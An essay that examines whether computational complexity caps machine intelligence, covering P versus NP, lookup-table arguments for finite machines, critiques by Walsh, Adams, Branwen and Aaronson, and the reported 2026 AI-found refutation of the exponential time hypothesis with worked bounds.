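# Does computational complexity limit how intelligent machines can become?

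## Complexity classes, finite machines and levels of intelligence

Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory a problem takes to solve, and how those amounts grow as the problem gets bigger. For many practical problems, such as timetabling, route planning or checking a circuit design, every known method that always gives the right answer becomes too slow to be practical on large inputs. Some critics of AI forecasts conclude that this slowness limits what any machine can do (the bounding argument). Others reply that the classes into which theorists sort problems do not set such a limit by themselves, even for an ordinary computer with a fixed amount of memory (the finite-machine reply). The two sides often mean different things by "hard", "machine" and "intelligence".

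### Running time

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions, each called an instance. An instance of the travelling salesman problem consists of a list of cities, the distances between them and a limit on total distance. The question is whether some tour visits every city once and returns to the start within that limit. Another standard example is 3-SAT. Its instances are formulas such as "(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)", in which "and" joins the brackets and each bracket contains three true-or-false variables, any of which may be negated, joined by "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false values makes the whole formula true.

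The size of an instance, n, is here the number of cities or variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines an algorithm's running time as the largest number of basic steps it takes on any input of size n, which is the worst case. The average case is the average number of steps over a stated probability distribution of inputs, and it can be far lower.

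Theorists compare running times with big-O notation, which ignores constant factors. A function g(n) is O(f(n)) if there are constants c and n₀ such that g(n) < c·f(n) for every n ≥ n₀. So 7n² + 300 is O(n²), but n³/1000 is not, because it eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n². These statements are asymptotic, meaning that they describe growth as n goes to infinity.

The most important growth rates are polynomial, such as n² and n³, and exponential, such as 2ⁿ. The table gives the number of steps and the time they take on a machine that does 10⁹ steps a second.

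| Running time | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n² | 100 steps: 0.0000001 s | 2,500 steps: 0.0000025 s | 10,000 steps: 0.00001 s |
| n³ | 1,000 steps: 0.000001 s | 125,000 steps: 0.000125 s | 1,000,000 steps: 0.001 s |
| 2ⁿ | 1,024 steps: 0.000001 s | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ steps: 1.13 × 10⁶ s (13 days) | 1.27 × 10³⁰ steps: 1.27 × 10²¹ s (40 trillion years) |

At n = 10, the cubic and exponential algorithms take about the same time. At n = 100, the cubic algorithm takes a millisecond and the exponential one takes nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares this gap to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

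Some exponential algorithms are also much faster than others. The obvious method for the travelling salesman problem tries every order of the n cities, up to n! of them. In 1962 Richard Bellman found a better method, which stores the shortest path through each small subset of the cities and uses these to find the paths through larger subsets. It takes about 2ⁿ·n² steps. For 20 cities on the machine in the table, the obvious method takes 77 years and Bellman's takes less than half a second. For 50 cities, Bellman's method takes 89 years. The best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch.

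### P, NP and the hardest problems in NP

A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input size, n. The class P holds every problem that some algorithm solves in at most about nᵏ steps, for some fixed k. Formally, these are the steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that a Turing machine can imitate a model of the ordinary desktop computer with at most a cubic slowdown, so P contains the same problems whichever machine is used to define it.

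Theorists usually treat "in P" as a stand-in for "feasible", although the match is only approximate. Aaronson concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would in practice be much faster than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, even though the first is exponential and the second polynomial. Theorists became comfortable equating P with feasibility because polynomial algorithms have so often turned out to be fast and exponential ones slow.

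NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. Both running examples belong to it. An algorithm can check a tour by adding up the distances and comparing the total with the budget, and it can check an assignment of true and false by reading through the formula. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial" as people often suppose, and every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether a solution that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly. A 3-SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and the bottom row of the table corresponds to trying them all.

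Some problems in NP are at least as hard as all the others. Computer scientists show this with a reduction, a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of problem X into an instance of problem Y with the same answer. Given a fast algorithm for Y, one can then solve X quickly by translating it into Y first. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 independently found the first natural examples of NP-complete problems. Cook's was satisfiability, which is 3-SAT without the limit of three variables per bracket. The proof uses the fact that every problem in NP has a procedure for checking proposed solutions. One can write out a run of that procedure, step by step, as a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when some proposed solution would pass the check.

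Both 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem are NP-complete. If anyone found a polynomial-time algorithm for either, every problem in NP would have one, and P would equal NP. (The version that asks for the shortest tour, with no budget, is NP-hard but not strictly NP-complete, since NP contains only yes-or-no questions.)

### Four meanings of "hard"

There are at least four situations in which people say that computers "cannot solve" a problem, and they support the bounding argument to different degrees.

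An undecidable problem is one that no algorithm can solve. The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no Turing machine can answer correctly for every program, however long it runs. Solving it would require hypercomputation, which means computing functions that no Turing machine can compute. The travelling salesman problem, by contrast, is decidable, because trying every tour will solve it, given enough time.

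A proved lower bound is a minimum amount of time or memory that any algorithm needs to solve a particular solvable problem. Most such bounds come from the hierarchy theorems, the first of which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. These theorems show that machines can always solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². The theorems also show that P is strictly smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is one of the hardest problems in EXP. It follows, without any unproved assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm can play perfectly on boards of every size. This result applies to boards that grow without limit, so it doesn't give a minimum time for the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

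The case for a limit is weaker for 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem because it depends on an unproven conjecture. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves either problem, and any use of this result must state that condition. A conditional bound loses its support when the conjecture behind it is refuted. This happened to many bounds in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, though the refutation did not show that those bounds were false.

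For other problems, nobody has found a fast algorithm or proved that none exists. Factoring an n-digit number into primes is the famous case. The fastest known method takes about 2 to the power n^(1/3) steps, according to Aaronson, which is well below 2ⁿ but far above any polynomial. No one has shown factoring to be NP-hard either, so even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether it is hard. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, calls it one of the most perplexing puzzles in complexity theory. Rumours spread in November 2026 that OpenAI or Anthropic had a polynomial-time method, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation as of 25 November.

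The best known algorithm for a heavily studied problem can remain slower than the best possible one for decades, so a long failure to find a much faster algorithm is weak evidence that none exists. One example is matrix multiplication, a routine operation on square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for an n-by-n grid. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that the exponent fell to 2.807 in 1969 and 2.376 in 1990, but only to 2.371177 over the next 36 years, a record that Google DeepMind set in August 2026. About two months later, OpenAI published an algorithm with an exponent of 2.25 plus an arbitrarily small amount, one of the results listed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Matrix multiplication was in P all along, so this example does not suggest that NP-complete problems will turn out to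 have fast algorithms.

### P versus NP in December 2026

P versus NP is still open. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. The OpenAI release that included the matrix algorithm consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems, and in Fortnow's judgement none of them brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

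Nearly all complexity theorists assume that P ≠ NP. Fortnow does too, but does not expect to live to see a proof, by human or machine. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that a proof has to exclude every possible polynomial-time algorithm, including bizarre ones that never search for a solution, and theorists have no general way to reason about what such algorithms do, short of running them. The argument behind the hierarchy theorems does not carry over to P versus NP, because it works equally well when every machine has free access to an outside source of answers, and P equals NP with some such sources but not with others. Far weaker statements also remain unproven. Nobody has even shown that satisfiability lacks an algorithm with running time n².

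One anonymous reader of the post objected that having to exclude infinitely many algorithms cannot be the real obstacle, since Turing did that for the halting problem with a short proof. Another replied that it is much easier to prove things about machines with unlimited time than about machines limited to polynomial time. That seems right, but it explains only why the problem is difficult, not why it should stay unsolved for a lifetime. Fortnow's June post also described a huge gap between the combinatorial conjectures AI had been settling and the Millennium Prize problems, yet one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was resolved within six months. The forecast deserves less weight than the technical obstacles, which are solid.

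Computational Complexity makes a point in passing that matters more for the dispute about machine intelligence. Settling whether P equals NP might not settle which problems computers can solve in practice. P might equal NP only through an algorithm too slow to use, or P might differ from NP while existing programs work well on the instances people care about.

### Finite machines and Turing machines

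All of these theorems are about Turing machines, which have unlimited memory, while real computers have a fixed amount. A computer with m bits of memory, counting disk and registers, can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, because each bit is either 0 or 1. What it does next depends only on its present state and any input, so it is a finite-state machine, meaning a machine with a fixed, finite number of possible internal states. With 300 bits, that number is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). With one gigabyte, it takes about 2.4 billion digits to write down. If the computer runs on fixed rules without new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps, and once it returns to an earlier state it loops forever.

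A Turing machine also has a finite set of internal states and a fixed table of rules, but it reads and writes symbols on a tape that never runs out. Complexity theory needs this unlimited tape because it studies how running time grows as the input length n goes to infinity, and a device with finite memory cannot store inputs beyond a certain length. A theory tied to one memory size would also need rewriting with every new model of computer.

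Applying a theorem about idealised machines to physical ones requires extra assumptions, and Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, sets out two. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can model the information processing of any physically possible system to any desired precision. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis, in Mole's version, holds that no physical system has an exponential speed advantage over a Turing machine. (Other writers use that name for the equation of "feasible" with "polynomial".) Neither is a theorem, though Mole considers both safe to assume for brains and sees quantum mechanics as the only likely source of exceptions to the second. Even together, the two theses don't determine the value of n at which a computation becomes impractical.

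### What "level of intelligence" can mean

Intelligence has no agreed technical definition. In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy competing ones. A sceptic can fairly object that "complexity caps the level of machine intelligence" is too vague to be true or false, but the objection applies equally to the claim that complexity sets no cap. Both sides can answer it by saying what they mean by intelligence.

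One sense of a machine's level of intelligence is breadth, or how many kinds of task it can do. Whether complexity limits breadth depends on what counts as a task. If a task is a problem as complexity theorists define it, requiring an exact answer for every instance of every size, then P ≠ NP would mean that no machine restricted to polynomial time could solve 3-SAT or the travelling salesman problem. But planning next week's rounds for forty delivery vans is a task of fixed size, so P ≠ NP, which concerns how running time grows with input size, does not settle whether a machine can do it.

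Intelligence can also mean how well and how fast a machine does its tasks. Two machines may both fail to find the shortest tour of 10,000 cities, while one gets within 1% of it in a minute and the other within 10% in a day. The second is worse at the task, even though the problem's complexity class is the same for both. People usually have this sense in mind when they ask whether AI will surpass humans, and *Complexity no Bar to AI* frames the dispute as a question about doing real-world tasks better than humans do. A limit that applies to both humans and machines does not determine which performs better. Mole notes that people cope with many NP-hard problems "competently but fallibly". Some tasks do have a ceiling set by the task itself, since no tour can be shorter than the shortest one.

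Legg and Hutter's own proposal is a formal score. They imagine an agent, π, that acts in an environment, μ, and receives rewards, and they define its intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, so simple environments count for most. The score cannot exceed 1. It therefore has a maximum by construction, which no computable agent attains, and anyone who says that intelligence in this sense has no upper limit is wrong for reasons unconnected with complexity classes. The formula also charges nothing for thinking time: an agent that ponders each move for a century scores as well as one that makes the same move in a second.

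If an agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, the definition implies that finite machines can nevertheless come as close to the maximum score as one likes. A finite number of environments carry almost all of the weight, the best strategy for them collects almost all of its reward within some finite number of moves, and a large enough table can list what to do at each of those moves. The table would be absurdly large, so on this measure the dispute is about how much more machinery each further gain in score requires.

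## The argument that complexity caps machine intelligence

Critics have used the bounding argument against different forecasts, and no single text makes the whole case. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales, used it against the idea of a technological singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially. He expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and denied only that runaway growth would follow.

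### Hardware growth and problem growth

People who predict a singularity often appeal to exponential trends such as Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Walsh replied that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with an algorithm whose running time grows faster than exponentially. One example is finding the shortest route through n cities by trying all n! orders. If computers double in speed every two years, it takes almost nine years before this method can handle 21 cities in the time it used to need for 20. Going from 100 cities to 101 takes more than 13 years. With an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps, each extra variable takes two years, however large n is.

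How much this proves depends on whether a better algorithm exists. Bellman's method solves the travelling salesman problem in far fewer than n! steps, so the n! figure describes a bad algorithm, not the problem. The hierarchy theorems guarantee that some problems need more than exponential time, but 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem both have algorithms that take roughly 2ⁿ steps or fewer. If hardware improves exponentially, the size of the instances it can solve for these two problems grows at least steadily.

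Walsh also pointed out that no increase in speed makes an undecidable problem decidable. He conceded that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, while AI relies on heuristics, which usually work but come with no guarantee. But he argued that heuristics have limits too, and that some classes of problem would be too hard for even a superhuman intelligence to solve approximately.

Walsh gave no theorem for this last claim, but some exist. Aaronson's *P ?= NP* (2017) describes the PCP theorem and its offshoots, which show that for many NP problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the answer to within a reasonable factor unless P = NP. In 1997, Johan Håstad proved one such result for 3-SAT formulas in which every bracket contains three different variables. Assigning true or false to the variables at random makes seven eighths of the brackets true on average. If P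 ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction above seven eighths, even on formulas where some assignment makes every bracket true.

These results are also about the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that does well on every formula, but a heuristic may still do much better on the formulas that arise in practice. Aaronson warns against taking too much comfort from this, because people rarely attempt searches they believe are hopeless, so they mostly see heuristics tried on problems where heuristics had a chance.

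Walsh's argument covers only machines that follow traditional models of computation. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near*, partly by appealing to other models. Walsh left the passage on complexity unchanged when he published a new version of *The Singularity May Never Be Near* in *AI Magazine* in 2017.

### Hardness for every solver

Adams (2026) makes a more general argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay published on 28 April on the website of Pebblebed, an investment firm. Keith Adams helped to start FAIR, Facebook's AI research lab, in 2013. The essay states Adams's position in a policy dispute and does not report a research result. Adams opposes drastic measures such as bans on whole branches of computing research, and considers the fears behind them too hard to falsify.

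According to Adams, the first problem is that "intelligence" has no technical definition that would let anyone prove theorems about what an intelligent system can do. The word "hard" does have such a definition. When theorists show that a problem is hard, the result covers every possible algorithm, including undiscovered ones, and doesn't depend on the details of the machine. This generality is the strongest part of the bounding argument. Greater intelligence may help a machine find the best algorithm for a problem, but the machine still can't do better than that algorithm allows.

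Adams's examples are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability and the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Such problems are so common in ordinary settings that AIs will probably be "boxed in" by them, just as people are. Adams adds that people could build such boxes deliberately. Cryptographers already do something similar when they design codes that attackers can break only by solving a hard problem.

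Adams understates how much theory there is about intelligence. Legg and Hutter's score defines intelligence mathematically, and theorists have proved results about it, even if few people use it in practice. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such result, that no agent can score higher than AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can fully implement.

Adams also contrasts the "settled theorems" of complexity theory with mere intuitions about intelligence. Yet the hardness of all three examples depends on P ≠ NP, which, as Adams concedes, nobody has proved. Adams relies instead on experts' near-unanimous belief that it is true. That belief is good evidence, but experts in this field can be wrong, as they were about the exponential time hypothesis. OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as Computational Complexity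 reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. A more serious gap is that Adams never estimates how large a problem must be before it stops a machine, so readers don't learn how restrictive the limit is.

### The argument in eight steps

The most explicit version of the bounding argument comes from an opponent. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI* to refute a family of claims, including Ramez Naam's that each increase in intelligence is harder to achieve than the last and Nathan Myhrvold's that computationally hard mathematics will always leave work for people. Branwen filled in the steps that such writers leave out. In slightly simplified form, the first five are premises:

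1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to difficult complexity classes. Branwen's examples include 3-SAT, the travelling salesman problem, training deep neural networks, proving theorems and playing Go.
2. Agents can solve tasks in NP or harder classes only at small sizes.
3. If so, the best agent will solve only slightly larger instances than other agents.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward in the real world.
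5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

The other three lead to the conclusion:

6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together will have only small consequences.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AIs will make little difference in the long term.

Branwen calls the argument valid, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, but considers each of premises 1 to 5 questionable or false. However, the argument needs some repairs to be valid. Premise 2 cannot be right as worded, because NP includes all the easy problems in P, so it has to refer to NP-hard problems and assume that P ≠ NP. Step 7 does not follow from the earlier steps, since a million small effects can add up to a large one. It is a further premise, which Branwen disputes separately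 by pointing out that people can copy software onto as much hardware as they have.

Premise 3 connects the mathematics to the comparison between agents, and its best support is simple arithmetic. Suppose the fastest possible algorithm for a problem with n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. An agent with a thousand times as much computing power as its rival can handle only ten more variables, say 60 instead of 50, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

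But P ≠ NP does not guarantee such a small gain. It would rule out polynomial-time algorithms but allow one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. With that algorithm, the same two agents could handle 134 and 214 variables, a difference of 60%. The exponential time hypothesis would have ruled out such an algorithm for 3-SAT. OpenAI's refutation of that hypothesis does not show that one exists, but defending premise 3 for 3-SAT now requires another assumption about how fast the running time grows.

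### Three possible conclusions

Step 8 is about consequences, but critics also use parts of the argument to support three claims about intelligence itself. The first is that performance has a ceiling that no agent can exceed, whatever its design. The second is that returns diminish steeply, so each further gain takes much more computing power than the last. The third is that the gap between machines and people will stay small.

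| Conclusion | Premises needed | Further assumption needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling on any agent | 1 and 2 | Something limits the total amount of computation |
| Steeply diminishing returns | 1, 2 and 3, plus 4 if performance means real-world reward | Running times grow exponentially or nearly so, and better algorithms do not make up for it |
| Small gap between machines and people | 1, 2 and 3, plus 4, 5 and 7 if the claim is about effects on the world | People already perform close to the best possible level |

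Complexity can cap machine intelligence only if computation is limited, because 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem are decidable, and a machine with unlimited time and memory could solve any instance of either. Physics may well limit these resources, but complexity theory does not. Undecidable problems set a ceiling even without physical limits, but only on answering every instance correctly. The existence of a ceiling also does not show how high it is. Walsh saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to whatever limits exist, and little reason to assume that they are far beyond it.

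Diminishing returns do not imply a ceiling. In a separate argument, Walsh imagined a system in which each improvement is half the size of the one before, so that its intelligence never more than doubles. Yampolskiy replied with the standard counterexample, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose terms keep shrinking while the total grows without limit. The total passes 10 only at the 12,367th term, but it eventually passes every number. To establish a ceiling, a critic therefore has to show how quickly the gains shrink.

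Better algorithms complicate the case for diminishing returns. Yampolskiy had argued earlier that if P ≠ NP, some classes of problem will always be only approximately solvable, and that better solutions to them will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. Bellman's method is a counterexample to the second claim. Although still exponential, it finds exact solutions far faster on the same machine, entirely because of a better idea.

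The small-gap conclusion matters most for forecasts about AI, and it is the hardest of the three to support. If a person tests one 3-SAT assignment a second and a machine tests a billion, then in an hour the person can try every assignment for a formula with 11 variables, and the machine can do so for one with 41. Making the machine a thousand times faster would raise its limit only to 51. Returns diminish steeply, but the original machine can still handle formulas with almost four times as many variables as the person can. Diminishing returns keep the gap small only if people have already reached the point where more computing power helps little.

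Walsh's argument supports diminishing returns and a ceiling on some classes of problem, but he expects superhuman machines and so rejects the claim that the gap between humans and machines will be small. Adams argues for a ceiling. Adams's remark that AIs will be boxed in as people are also suggests a small gap, but Adams gives no argument that the limits on AIs and people are similar.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, accept that complexity will limit even an AI that outperforms large organisations of human experts. They add that the limits are often worst-case bounds, and that it is hard to tell from them whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many AIs work together, and suggest that diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power may determine where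 progress ends.

### The same limit for brains and computers

Aaronson makes the most direct objection to the small-gap conclusion. If P ≠ NP, all classical digital computation has a limit, but that limit plausibly applies to human brains as much as to electronic computers, so the conjecture implies nothing about how the two differ. To defeat humanity, machines would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than the ones people inherited from evolution, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Conversely, a proof that P = NP would not guarantee that machines would win.

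This objection does not refute the claim that intelligence has a ceiling. A limit on every possible agent would apply to brains too, and Adams says that it does. Nor does the objection refute diminishing returns, which depend on how fast the running time grows and not on who is doing the computing. It refutes only the inference that the gap between machines and people will be small because they share a limit. The speed of light limits both bicycles and spacecraft, yet they travel at very different speeds. But Aaronson's point does not show that the gap will be large either.

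Complexity theory offers little support for the objection that people have some ability that machines lack. As Aaronson wrote in 2011, theorists call a problem intractable when experience suggests that it is at least as hard for people as for computers, and computers have a definite advantage in factoring. Anyone who thinks that no machine could pass as human in conversation would have to conjecture that the task, or writing a program to do it, needs an astronomical amount of time or memory, and Aaronson saw no prospect of a proof.

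Aaronson described two ways people might keep an advantage over machines. Skills such as painting or writing poetry might be so unlike mathematical problems that neither kind of task translates efficiently into the other. People might also be better at special cases of NP-complete problems that have some overall pattern. For example, a person sees at once that 1,001 pigeons cannot fit into 1,000 holes with at most one in each. Given the same puzzle as a formula, the satisfiability programs of 2011 would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps.

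Aaronson's other examples of problems with an overall pattern were proving Fermat's Last Theorem and designing faster algorithms. People no longer seem to have a secure advantage over machines in these areas. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among recent AI achievements, and OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis amounts to a faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

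Humans and machines that share a limit can also differ in speed, memory and numbers. Genewein and colleagues note that more computing power lets an AI think faster, hold more in working memory and run as many identical copies, none of which a brain can do. If a machine runs the same algorithm as a person but a million times faster, its advantage is a constant factor, which complexity classes ignore.

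## What a complexity class says about a machine of fixed size

Complexity classes ignore particular input sizes as well as constant factors, and the first half of the finite-machine reply depends on this. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues informally that results in complexity theory mostly describe how fully general solutions behave as problems grow. According to the post, even if P ≠ NP, a superintelligence might still solve any particular instance of an NP-hard problem, for example by exploiting a regularity in it. The post concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or human abilities, but its argument does not support so broad a conclusion.

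### The fixed-size argument

No single text sets out this half of the reply in full. A reconstruction from standard facts has four steps:

1. A complexity class describes how the cost of a problem grows over an infinite family of inputs.
2. A real machine has finite memory and a finite life, so it only ever meets inputs up to some size N.
3. For any yes-or-no problem, some finite table lists the right answer to every input up to size N, and a machine that uses the table answers in constant time.
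4. So the fact that a problem belongs to a hard class does not by itself imply that a given finite machine must fail on the inputs it meets.

Only step 3 needs a proof. If the inputs are written as strings of 0s and 1s, there are 2^(N+1) − 1 strings of length N or less, counting the empty one. A finite-state machine can have a separate state for each string. It starts in the state for the empty string and, after each symbol, moves to the state for the string it has read so far. For N = 2 it has seven states, for the empty string, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each state has the label "yes" or "no", whichever is the right answer for its string. The machine reads at most N symbols before it answers. Since N is fixed, its running time never exceeds a fixed number of steps, which is what O(1), or constant time, means.

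The proof shows that for each size N, some finite machine succeeds. Whether a particular machine succeeds depends on N and on the machine's own size and speed, and a complexity class specifies none of these.

A constant-time program can still take a long time. For example, a program that tries every order of up to 50 cities runs in constant time, because the number of orders never exceeds 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴. The proof also doesn't show that the table would fit in any machine people could build.

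The proof that a lookup table exists also gives no way to find the answers in it. The same proof shows that, for every N, there is a correct table of which programs of up to N bits eventually stop. But no algorithm can produce that table for every N, because that algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For 3-SAT, an algorithm can fill in the table, but only by solving all the instances.

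This is why the conclusion of *10 quick takes about AGI* is too strong. The growth rates behind complexity classes can have severe practical consequences at a given size, even though a problem's membership in a class does not imply that a machine will fail to solve it. For example, trying every assignment is already infeasible at 100 variables. To prove that this limits a machine, a critic would have to show that every algorithm is similarly slow at that size, which P ≠ NP would not imply.

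Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the practice of covering all sizes to Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 wanted a precise sense in which a new algorithm for matching points in a network was "good". Edmonds required the bound on running time to hold at every size because he feared that someone might otherwise rig the problem with a few unnaturally hard small instances. He also warned that a rigid criterion could hold back practical algorithms that did not satisfy it.

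### The exponential time hypothesis

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 shows how much an asymptotic result can differ from its practical effect. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It holds that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. Unlike P ≠ NP, it also rules out intermediate running times such as 2^(√n).

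Even while most experts believed the hypothesis, it gave no minimum time for any particular formula, because nobody knew c. The best algorithm before October took about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n), so c was at most 0.386 and could have been far smaller. If c were one millionth, 2^(cn) would be two steps for a formula with a million variables.

The strong exponential time hypothesis concerns k-SAT, in which each bracket contains at most k variables. It holds that as k grows, the best possible running time approaches the 2ⁿ steps needed to try every assignment. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

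OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. Divide the exponent by n and what remains is a constant times log log n / √log n. This tends to zero as n grows, because √log n grows faster than log log n. So whatever positive c anyone proposes, the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn), and the hypothesis is false. A simplified proof by Shiva Kintali makes this explicit. As the consultant John D. Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, it gives, for each fixed ε > 0, an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes about 2^(εn) steps.

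The strong version is false for the same reason. With ε = 1/2, it requires some k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(n/2) steps, but for every k the new algorithm takes fewer steps than that once n is large enough. The strong version also implies the ordinary one, so refuting the ordinary one refutes both.

Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. According to its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. People have since found simpler arguments. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas are their own.

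### How the OpenAI algorithm works

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the method in the main text of OpenAI's paper. The method counts the assignments that make a formula true, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist.

Counting would be much easier if the formula split into separate groups of variables. If 100 variables fell into two groups of 50 and no bracket contained variables from both, one could count the good assignments for each group and multiply the results, trying 2 × 2⁵⁰ assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split like this, so the algorithm makes a family of altered formulas, one for each value of a number T. At T = 0 the formula is the original. At certain other values it splits into small groups linked only by a few shared totals, such as the number of true variables in a group. The algorithm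 goes through each possible combination of these totals in turn.

For example, five of the eight possible assignments make "(x or y) and (y or z)" true. The brackets share y, so the formula does not split. Suppose we replace y, only in the second bracket, with the blend (1 − T)·y + T·z, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Each assignment then gets a score that depends on T, and the scores add up to 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second bracket becomes "z or z", so the formula splits. Three assignments of x and y make the first bracket true and one assignment of z makes the second true, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3, which matches 5 − 2T. Because the total follows a straight line with slope −2, we can work back from 3 at T = 1 to 5 at T = 0, the count for the original formula.

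For larger formulas the line becomes a curve (a polynomial in T), and the algorithm reconstructs it from its values and rates of change at the points where the formula splits. Smaller groups are quicker to count, but they require more shared totals or more rates of change. With the best balance OpenAI's model found, the exponent grows more slowly than n, but the ratio of the exponent to n falls only about as fast as the square root of the number of digits in n rises. An appendix to the paper reaches the slightly better bound given above by a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

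### Where the saving begins

The bound does not specify the constant in the O term or the base of the logarithms. The table uses 1 for the constant and 2 for the base, and ignores the polynomial factor.

| Variables, n | log n | log log n / √log n | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 16 | 4/4 = 1 | 2ⁿ |
| 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 2^(0.75n) |
| 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 256 | 8/16 = 0.5 | 2^(0.5n) |
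| 2⁵⁵⁸ ≈ 10¹⁶⁸ | 558 | 9.12/23.62 = 0.386 | 2^(0.386n) |

At 65,536 variables, the bound is the same as for trying every assignment, and between 16 and 65,536 variables it is worse. The exponent doesn't fall to half the number of variables until there are 2²⁵⁶ of them. Listing that many variables, at one atom each, would use about a thousandth of the atoms in the observable universe, and the algorithm would still need 2 to the power 5.8 × 10⁷⁶ steps.

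In the bottom row, the new bound matches the earlier record, which the open-problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* gives as 1.307032ⁿ for an algorithm that makes random choices. The earlier algorithm still takes exponential time, but for 100 variables, leaving out slower-growing factors, it needs about 4 × 10¹¹ steps. At a billion steps a second, that takes about seven minutes, compared with 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps. The October algorithm is the greater advance in asymptotic growth, but it saves no time on a formula of that size.

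The constant and the base of the logarithm make a large difference. Dias and Lima use natural logarithms, as OpenAI's paper does. With that base and a constant of 1, the bound is below 2ⁿ for every n above 2.7. With a constant of 2, it falls below 2ⁿ only beyond about 10³² variables. That threshold rises to about 10¹²⁶ with a constant of 3 and about 10³⁵¹⁷ with a constant of 10.

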